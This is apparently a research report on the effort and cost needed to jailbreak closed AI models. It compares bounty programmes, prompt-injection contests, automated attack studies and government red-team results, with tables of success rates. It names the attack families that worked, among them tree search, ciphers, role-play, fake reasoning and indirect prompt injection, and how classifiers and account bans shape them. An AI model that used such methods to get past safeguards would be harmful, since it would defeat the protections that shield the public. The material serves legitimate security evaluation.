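0DIN pays researchers to report AI flaws and tests every new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reported that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because the suspension cut the Fable 5 test short.

The counts are hard to interpret because Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say what counted as a working jailbreak. 0DIN also promotes a scanner for this kind of testing, so it benefits from showing that old techniques still work. Hall's article attributes the government's action to Pliny's post, but Anthropic and sources cited by Axios trace it to Amazon's report.

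The catalogue test is the clearest case in which access to the weights would have made little difference to speed. The 11 techniques worked within hours because somebody had already spent the time to find them, so testers with the weights could have saved a few hours at most. The result does not include the time spent on the original searches. Some of those searches may have used open-weight models, but Hall does not say where the techniques came from.

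Franco's automated study searched for new attacks as well as trying old ones. It started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, privacy, hate speech and fraud. The target models were available only through an API that returned text, so this was black-box testing. An attacker model rewrote the requests, and the study compared four methods. The attacker was a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen with its refusals removed so that it would write attacks. Published weights therefore helped with this search, but they were the attacker's weights, not the target models'.

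| Method | How the attack works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Tries branching sets of rewordings and keeps the most promising | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | Rewrites a prompt after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Persuasion | Rewords the request once, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | Uses encodings, ciphers and ready-made role-plays | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

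The percentages are confirmed successes divided by attempts, where one attempt is one attack applied to one request. Iterative refinement covered only part of the list of requests, and a smaller part for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, so the figures in that row are not directly comparable. The attacks took little effort, and no human expert helped write them. About half of the tree-search successes on Fable 5 came at the first step of refinement. The attacks did cost money, and Franco abandoned iterative refinement on Fable 5.1 after the account ran out of credit.

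An automatic scorer picked out answers that looked harmful, and five judge models from different companies reviewed them. Franco counted a success only when at least four judges agreed. The judges' review removed about 40% of the apparent tree-search successes on Fable 5 and 70% of those from iterative refinement. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the answers it saw, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. For tree search and persuasion combined, the success rate against Fable 5 was 4.45% if one judge was enough, 2.72% under the four-judge rule and 0.82% if all five had to agree. The published rates could also be too low, because the judges never saw harmful answers that the scorer had missed.

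Across all four methods, Franco confirmed 620 harmful answers from Fable 5. The largest category was hate speech, harassment and discrimination, with 182. Only 6 concerned cybersecurity, compared with 289 of the 1,315 confirmed answers from Opus 4.8. One would expect this difference if Anthropic's extra cyber safeguards worked, though Franco's paper does not isolate their effect. Fable 5 was weaker on some other subjects, including misinformation, where tree search and persuasion together succeeded on 21.7% of attempts, the highest rate among the three models.

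Fable 5 also returned an empty reply much more often than the other models. In the tree-search and persuasion tests, it gave some answer to 56.1% of attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that received an answer, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8, so much of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies. The unadjusted rate is still the better measure of protection, because an empty reply gives no help to somebody seeking dangerous information. The adjusted rate is more useful for understanding how the model behaves when it does answer. Franco did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, and expects them to reduce success in real use.

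Anthropic's own automated attacker had considerably more success on cyber tasks than Franco's tree search. It could run for up to 400 turns, and when the classifiers blocked it, it could go back and try another route. According to the system card, it completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8. Franco's search succeeded on 0.6% of cyber requests on Fable 5 and 11.4% on Opus 4.8. The tasks and graders differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but Fable 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in both tests. The higher success rates of Anthropic's attacker suggest that a shallow search with a weaker attacker can miss failures that a longer search would find, even without access to the target's weights.

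Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in one test and harder in another, which complicates Hall's picture of models becoming harder to jailbreak with each release. One-shot persuasion succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1, up from 0.42% against Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model in the later round, which may account for some of the increase, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%.

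### What each tester counted as a success

The reports on Fable 5 contradict one another less than their headlines suggest, because the testers were counting different things.

| Tester | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny | An answer on a sensitive subject despite the model's restrictions | Several answers, some of which Anthropic says came from another model |
| Amazon | Cybersecurity work that the safeguards were supposed to block | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration |
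| 0DIN | A known technique that still worked, by an unstated standard | 11 techniques |
| Franco | An answer that at least four of five AI judges called harmful | 620 answers |
| Participants in Anthropic's private bounty | Completing a set offensive cyber task | None in 2,000 submissions |

If a tester persuaded Fable 5 to write a convincing false news story about a vaccine, Franco's judges would probably count it, and 0DIN might add the technique to its list. The story would earn nothing in Anthropic's cyber bounty, whose tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware. If another tester got the model to point out a common bug in a piece of code, Amazon's researchers would call that a bypass, Franco's judges might see no harm in it, and Moussouris would say the model was doing its job.

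The units also differ, since 0DIN counted techniques and Franco counted harmful answers. A single technique can yield hundreds of harmful answers, so 0DIN's 11 and Franco's 620 could describe the same weaknesses. Franco's success rate across all four methods is only 0.9% (620 of 66,374 attempts) because the fixed templates account for most of the attempts and almost never work. The rate for tree search alone is 5%. Neither rate gives the chance that a determined attacker will eventually succeed, since an attacker can choose the best method and try again.

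Unlike Franco's program, the bounty participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. They also had to complete an entire task, which is harder than getting one harmful answer. Pliny and Anthropic still disagree about which model produced some of the answers, and a different definition of success would not settle that.

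### How much time the outsiders needed

Known techniques worked on Fable 5 within hours, Amazon had a bypass within two days, and Pliny claimed one within three. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had access before release, got answers to single cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it still could not reliably carry the attack through long tasks. All of these attempts relied on prompting the model. If Anthropic had published the weights, these searches could have been hours or days shorter, but the findings would have been the same.

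Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three and a half days before the suspension. Expert testers were still testing the model, and the announcement does not say how many hours they had spent. The evidence therefore sets only a lower limit on the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. It does not show that the public would have needed months, or that one exists.

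Publishing the weights would not have answered that question directly either, because the download would not have included the classifiers. To measure how much white-box access speeds up the search for a jailbreak of the full system, Anthropic would have to let some testers examine the classifiers too.

For the fastest claims, neither Hall nor the published accounts of Pliny's and Amazon's work give the testers' hours, the number of attempts or the number of people who failed. Fable 5 was also a heavily publicised release with unusual cyber capabilities, so outsiders probably broke it sooner than they would break an ordinary closed model.

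## What do bug bounties and competitions find, and for how much effort?

Bounties and competitions leave better records of effort than public jailbreakers do, because the organisers know who took part and can log every message. In a bounty, a developer pays for each valid find, while participants in a competition compete for prizes, usually by attacking models from several companies.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

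Anthropic has published detailed figures from two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block a closed model's answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's message. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty that Anthropic ran with the security company HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Each participant tried to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. They had a description of the system but could only send inputs and read outputs. A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts drawn from the answers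 of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as that model's average answer.

Anthropic's online announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports the results of a later public demo that ran from February 3 to 10, 2025.

| | Bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, all invited | 339, open to the public |
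| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Task | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, then usually one retry | An automatic grader that participants could rerun |
| Prizes on offer | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 for the first full pass, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
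| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

None of the 113 reports in the bounty answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model gives. That would be enough for a universal jailbreak if the definition required only a simple majority of the questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest. The best reports mainly reworded the questions to look harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored points because of their length. When answers needed as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions.

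One reported jailbreak looked universal at first, but Anthropic then found that a bug in its software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Nobody could have found this bug by examining the model's weights, because it was in the system that served the model.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards in place. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training and 14% on the normal model. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. On these prompts, nearly all of the reduction came from the classifiers, which a downloaded model lacks. But the participants had written the prompts to evade the classifiers, so the sample may understate how well refusal training works against more direct requests.

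No one passed all eight levels of the demo in the first five days, but four participants or teams did so in the last two days. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak and two combined several individual jailbreaks. The borderline jailbreak required feeding in parts of the answer to the last question. The successful methods were mostly familiar, such as ciphers, role-play and replacing incriminating words with harmless ones.

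### What the hours imply

If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*T*. This puts the upper limit at one jailbreak per 1,000 hours for the "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic quotes for the bounty, and one per 1,600 hours for the mean estimate of 4,720 hours. The true rate could be anywhere below those limits, including zero.

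The demo produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, or 0.27 per 1,000 hours. Because this rate rests on a single find, its 95% interval is wide, from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. At the demo's rate, the bounty's 4,720 hours would have produced none about 28% of the time, so the two results don't show that the bounty's system was harder to break.

The hours from the bounty and the demo should not be combined into a rate of one find in about 8,400 hours, because the two systems had different filters and a looser filter is usually easier to get past. The bounty's classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to offer to customers. Anthropic's improved classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals. The announcement does not identify the exact version that guarded the demo, but that version, like the improved one, focused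 on chemical weapons, so it was probably closer to the improved system.

Feedback also differed. Someone who can run an automatic grader after every attempt learns much faster than someone who submits a report and gets one more try. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have neither kind of feedback and would have to test an answer by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, whereas in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses.

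The rate of full passes was probably not constant. All four came in the last two of the seven days, so a test that stopped after five days would have found none. If effort had been even and each pass equally likely on any day, all four would have come in the last two days less than 1% of the time. Participants probably learned from the lower levels, and prize money was introduced only on the third day.

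The hour totals are rough estimates. For the bounty, Sharma and colleagues counted blocks of time in which each person used the system, then adjusted the total using participants' own reports, which they say may have inflated it. For the demo, The Decoder (2025) quoted an Anthropic researcher who gave totals of 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages on February 9, before anyone had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's final account gives almost the same totals, so it may leave out some of the last day's work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count probably excludes everyone who failed it.

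Prize money would be a poor measure of the hours people worked. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour in the bounty and $15 in the demo. At $150 an hour, the labour in the demo would have cost $555,000, ten times what the winners received.

### Later bounties

Anthropic kept paying people to attack newer versions of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems by the number of high-risk jailbreaks found per thousand queries. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

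| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| A small filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| A probe of the model's activations that passes suspicious cases to a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

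The oldest design in the table is the same kind of system that nobody broke in the first bounty, which ran for two months. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in this design and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. It could therefore be broken by people with more time, higher prizes or better ideas.

The improvement from the oldest system to the newest is less certain than it looks from the rates. If the newest were as easy to break as the oldest, the expected number of high-risk finds in 198,000 queries would be 3.7, and there would be about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the programme for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for jailbreaks that answered only some questions, and gave participants practice questions with the marking criteria.

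Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as before, the rate could still be as high as 1.7 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, a weaker limit than the original bounty gave. Anthropic's bounty before the launch of Fable 5 involved roughly 1,000 hours of attack, which rules out only rates above three per 1,000 hours.

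The only high-risk find in the newest system took its finder 30 hours, but all participants together spent 58 times as long. The participants' skill also matters. Bounty participants failed to find a universal jailbreak in the third system in the table in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks in that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

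A successful jailbreak may also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers. It got 74% right without an attack, 49% under one and 32% under the other. An attacker who gets past the filters this way gains less than the word "universal" implies, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that a careful attacker could lose less accuracy.

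Bounties now run continuously, and their results are harder to see. Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes Anthropic's standing programme, which pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological information. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model and its classifiers. The programme page does not report the number of jailbreaks found, hours spent or participants. Participants in both this programme and OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders depend on the companies for any count.

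### Competitions

Competitions attract more people than bug bounties and publish more, but mostly test something different. Many ask entrants for a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model ignore the instructions an application gave it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in an email, file or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. The model may then do something it would not have refused if the user had asked, so a successful injection need not be a jailbreak.

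HackAPrompt, held in 2023, was one of the first large contests. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts. In ten challenges, they tried to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key, for prizes worth $37,500. Participants solved nine challenges within the first few days but never solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

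Participants could choose among GPT-3 and ChatGPT, both closed, and Google's FLAN-T5-XXL, whose weights are public. They succeeded in 7% of attempts on each closed model and 8% on FLAN. The contest page gave the same kind of access to all three, so the similar rates suggest that an open-weight model is not much easier to trick with prompts alone. However, effort was uneven because Schulhoff and colleagues gave double points for beating ChatGPT and a separate prize for FLAN.

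In August 2023 the AI Village, a group that runs events at the DEF CON hacker conference, let attendees attack several companies' models. It has repeated the exercise since, and the DEF CON 2024 bounty targeted an open model.

The largest contests since then have come from Gray Swan AI, a company that runs an online arena for attacking models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers its challenge of March and April 2025, which had a prize pool of $171,800. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools, such as medical databases or online shops. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. This time the injection also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to the user.

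| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice page only | Over 2,800 in the whole contest | 560,161 | 43,295 | 13 |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 29 |
| Gray Swan, reported in 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 31 |

The number of attempts needed per success depends heavily on the target. In the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026, participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, or about one in 12 against one in 200. Even the lower rate is far higher than that of Anthropic's participants, who made one high-risk find in 198,000 queries. Gray Swan's participants needed the model to take one harmful action, whereas Anthropic's needed detailed answers to several questions. Gray Swan's participants could also see the conversation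 in advance, and companies were asked to switch off their filters, so the contest tested only the models' own training.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. In HackAPrompt, 7.7% of the prompts people tried on the practice page worked, compared with 83% of the prompts they submitted. The 2025 Gray Swan challenge reported an average success rate of 12.7% per session. Dividing its successes by its attempts gives 3.4%.

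### How many finds are repeats?

A contest can record far more successful attacks than distinct flaws. The 2025 challenge combined 22 models with 44 scenarios, for 968 possible pairs. Every model failed in every scenario, so at most 968 of the 62,000 successes were the first for their pair. The other 98% made a model fail in a scenario where it had already failed, although some must have used a new technique.

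HackAPrompt gave shorter prompts higher scores, so participants spent the days before the deadline trimming prompts that already worked. Each trimmed version counted as another success.

Dziemian and colleagues tried to count the techniques. A language model labelled the techniques in every submission, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. A clustering program sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups, another language model merged the groups, and the researchers checked the result by hand and settled on 27 techniques. By that count, the 8,648 successes used at most 27 techniques. But their clustering method requires a person to choose the number of groups beforehand, and merging the groups more cautiously might have left 60 techniques or 200.

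A search for nearly identically worded attacks that worked in at least three scenarios found five templates, covering only 117 attacks. The most successful template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One person contributed all 63 versions of it, and three other people each contributed every version of another template. These near-duplicates therefore came mainly from people reusing their own best ideas, not from copying strangers. Most of the successful attacks differ in wording but use similar strategies.

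*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids choosing between the two. It breaks each jailbreak into its ingredients, ignores any that all the jailbreaks share, and measures the overlap between each pair as the number of ingredients they share divided by the number of different ingredients in the two combined. Suppose one jailbreak combines role-play and a cipher, another combines role-play and translation, and a third splits the request into parts. The first two have an overlap of 1/3, and the third has no overlap with either. If all jailbreaks are weighted equally, the effective number of jailbreaks is the square of the count divided by the sum of all the overlaps, counting each pair twice and including each jailbreak's overlap of 1 with itself. Here that is 9 ÷ (3 + 2/3), or about 2.5. Ten jailbreaks would count as anything from one, if they were identical, to ten, if they had nothing in common.

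Participants also reuse techniques from one contest to the next, even though new models enter each time. Fake reasoning, in which the attacker writes text that looks like the model's own thoughts, was among the common strategies in the 2025 challenge and had the highest success rate in the later challenge. Role-play and ciphers appeared in both of Anthropic's tests.

This repetition makes it harder to attribute new findings to weight access. If testers with a model's weights reported that it was vulnerable to fake reasoning, their finding would very likely be a duplicate.

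### Do discoveries level off?

Dziemian and colleagues plot cumulative successes on each model against the number of attempts, and the lines are roughly straight. They reasonably read this as a sign that models stay vulnerable under sustained pressure. A straight line does not show that participants kept finding new tricks, because one person repeating a single working trick would also produce one.

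For some models, successful attacks became more frequent partway through. For two of the open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, this change coincided with participants discovering a template that worked widely. After such a discovery, successes come faster, but participants may not find new techniques any faster. OpenAI's o3 was added to the 2025 challenge late, after participants had practised on other models for weeks. The organisers warned that this might have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

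Counting broken scenarios gives a different result from counting successes. In the main contest, participants broke all 37 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with roughly 1,670 successes, or about 45 per scenario. They broke 13 of the 37 on Claude Opus 4.5. More attempts could have broken others, but the number of successes alone is not enough to estimate how many.

Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet found. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating each part of a program that a test can reach as a species. An estimate of the total also shows what share has been found. One estimate of 8.7 million species on Earth implied that biologists had catalogued 14% of them after two centuries of work.

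The Good–Turing estimate could be applied to a contest. It puts the chance that the next success uses a new technique at roughly the number of techniques seen exactly once, divided by the number of successes so far. If 1,000 successes used 40 techniques and 5 of those appeared once, the chance would be 0.5%, and organisers might wait for 200 more successes before seeing a new one. If 80 techniques had appeared once, the chance would be 8%, and the search would be far from finished.

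The estimate's reliability depends on how researchers sort the techniques. When they merge 1,000 groups into 27, they absorb the rare techniques into the common ones, and the estimate falls towards zero regardless of what the participants did. A fair test would set the merging rule before the contest and record when each technique first appeared.

Participants also differ too much for their number to mean much. In the later Gray Swan contest, a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. If that holds elsewhere, another thousand casual users would mostly repeat what others had found, while a few people with an unusual skill or tool could add new techniques.

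## How long do professional red teams need?

Bounties and competitions attract everyone from beginners to specialists, and most of the hours participants put in produce no jailbreaks. Professional red teams are small groups that attack models for a living. Developers often invite them to test a model before release and share details of its safeguards that the public never learns. The time these teams take to find a jailbreak is therefore probably close to the shortest anyone could achieve without the weights.

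### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that began testing models in November 2023, has the longest public record of this work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. By then, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. It does not publish a threshold for "universal", but says the attacks worked across a range of malicious requests. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

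The best-known figures compare two leading models released six months apart, which the Institute does not name. An expert searched each model for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first model and over seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long.

The Institute measured how long the expert took to get each model to comply with a high proportion of the requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The two attacks worked about equally well, but the expert broke the first model with a flaw that was already public and had to invent a new attack for the second. As with 0DIN's catalogue of known techniques, the ten minutes spent on the first model leave out the time it originally took to find the flaw. If that search had taken five hours, the effort of discovery would have risen by less than half,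 not 40-fold. The 40-fold figure is a poor measure of discovery because it compares reusing a known flaw with inventing a new attack, but it is still useful to defenders because it shows that public attacks no longer worked.

The seven hours also depended on techniques the team had developed over two years, and the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. It published a single figure for each model and did not indicate how much another expert's time might differ. It warns that a high compliance rate does not show that the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them.

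Unlike bounty figures, these don't leave out abandoned searches, because the team eventually broke every system. By contrast, participants in Anthropic's 2025 public demo spent a total of about 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak. The systems were different, so the gap is not a precise measure of skill, but it suggests that a few specialists can match a very large crowd.

### The same testers on different targets

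Xander Davies, whose team at the Institute does this work, has published more of the team's times. In his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

| What differed between the targets | Shorter time | Longer time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
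| Provider, among recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Subject of the requests, on the same model | 10 minutes, other harmful subjects | 5 hours, biological misuse | 30 |

The last row is the most informative because only the protection changed, while the testers, the model and their access to it stayed the same. Companies have added classifiers and training specifically against biological misuse, and these do little to stop other harmful requests. Davies thinks this explains why the public debate is so confusing. A company can truthfully report that its model resisted attack for hours, while people on social media post toxic answers from the same model on the day of its release.

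Investment may not explain the whole difference between subjects. UK AISI suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, since a filter can block more without annoying ordinary customers. A company that spent as much on safeguards for cybersecurity as for one of these subjects might get less protection.

Greater capability does not seem to be the main cause of the improvement. The Institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan contest. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but far less than 40 times more. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can process an unusual language or encoding that its monitor cannot.

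The Institute jailbroke open-weight models quickly, in about the time it needed for less well defended closed products, or for well defended products on less protected subjects.

### Testing before release

UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that outsiders have no comparable channel.

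VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. It also reported that red teams found seven universal exploits. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tested GPT-5. Its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reported that GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those on OpenAI's earlier o3 model, but that FAR.AI had still bypassed all the real-time safeguards.

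OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red teams had access from June 3 and tested for more than a month, and UK AISI ran several rounds of its own testing.

| Model | Testers | What they found | What OpenAI had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitors | Changed the products, the enforcement of its policies and the training of its classifiers |
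| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | A full bypass of the real-time safeguards | Mitigated it before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four private red teams | An unstated number of findings, from a search for universal jailbreaks | Mitigated all of them before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | Worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific ones reported |

The Institute often needed only hours to develop its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some kept working throughout long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits, and they did not appear to reduce its ability on public tests of offensive cyber skills. The Institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A mitigation therefore blocked a particular attack, but it is weak evidence of how long the next one would take to find.

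The time needed does not seem to have risen much since the previous model. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* states that the Institute's universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI issued a fix, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking it.

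OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best attack on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely impaired it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

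OpenAI owns the weights and could have used them in this search, although it does not say whether it did. The Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks without the weights, so OpenAI's complete access to its own model still left some for outsiders to find. The two efforts are not directly comparable, because OpenAI does not publish the Institute's success rates on the same tasks.

### What the testers could see

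Contracted testers had several advantages over an ordinary user. The last column gives the likely benefit of each.

| What OpenAI provided | To whom | How it probably shortened the search |
|---|---|---|
| The written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations | UK AISI in both years, the private teams in 2026 | Testers could see why the monitor had blocked an answer or let it through. |
| Its internal policy | UK AISI in both years | Testers knew exactly where the boundary lay. |
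| Classifier verdicts in real time | UK AISI and the private teams in 2026 | Testers learned from every attempt, including unsuccessful ones. |
| Versions of the model with some guardrails removed | UK AISI in 2025 | Testers could study the filters without also having to overcome refusals. |
| Selected safeguards switched off | UK AISI in 2025 | Testers could attack one layer at a time. |
| No account bans | UK AISI in 2025 | Testers could continue after triggering many alarms. |

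OpenAI calls the 2026 arrangement grey-box access, a loose use of the term because the testers mainly gained a view of the safeguards and little extra control over the model. Anthropic has worked with governments in a similar way. It reported that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had each evaluated several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

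Account bans can make an attack much harder for an outsider than for a tester whose account is exempt. Suppose that developing an attack takes 400 messages that set off an alarm, and that the company bans an account after 20 alarms. The exempt tester could finish in an afternoon. A criminal would need 20 accounts, and would have to keep the company from noticing that one person owned them all. OpenAI reported that by the end of the 2025 work, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many alarms. The Institute's hours therefore understate the effort an outsider would need for the same attack.

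The testers got this help from seeing how the safeguards outside the model worked, not from the weights. Nobody can learn those details from a downloaded model. A developer that wants faster discovery can share them with selected testers and keep the weights private.

Some flaws, like the software bug in Anthropic's first bounty, lie outside the model. CAISI, which used ChatGPT agent to help with its search, found two security vulnerabilities in the agent's software that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

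### What a jailbreak costs to find

UK AISI measured hours on unnamed models, whereas FAR.AI measured cost and named the models. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four closed models for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. It collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

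FAR.AI then tested each combination in stages, separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber requests. If an attack succeeded on at least four of eight requests in a subject, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones. If it succeeded on at least half of those, FAR.AI tried it on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set (54 requests).

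| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |

The average is simply the amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5 that implies a total of about $3,700, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro about $5,000. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, so FAR.AI also estimated what one careful attacker would pay to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak. In simplified form:

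cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × a correction for near-duplicates

The attacker screens each combination on eight requests and drops the weak combinations. Each remaining one needs 103 attempts in total, including the first eight, for reasonable statistical confidence that it passes the 75% mark. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a fifth of combinations survive screening, one in 50 is universal, and near-duplicates double the number of combinations the attacker must test. The average combination then takes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts, and the search costs $0.02 × 27 × 50 × 2 = $54. Without screening, every combination would take 103 attempts and the search would cost about $206.

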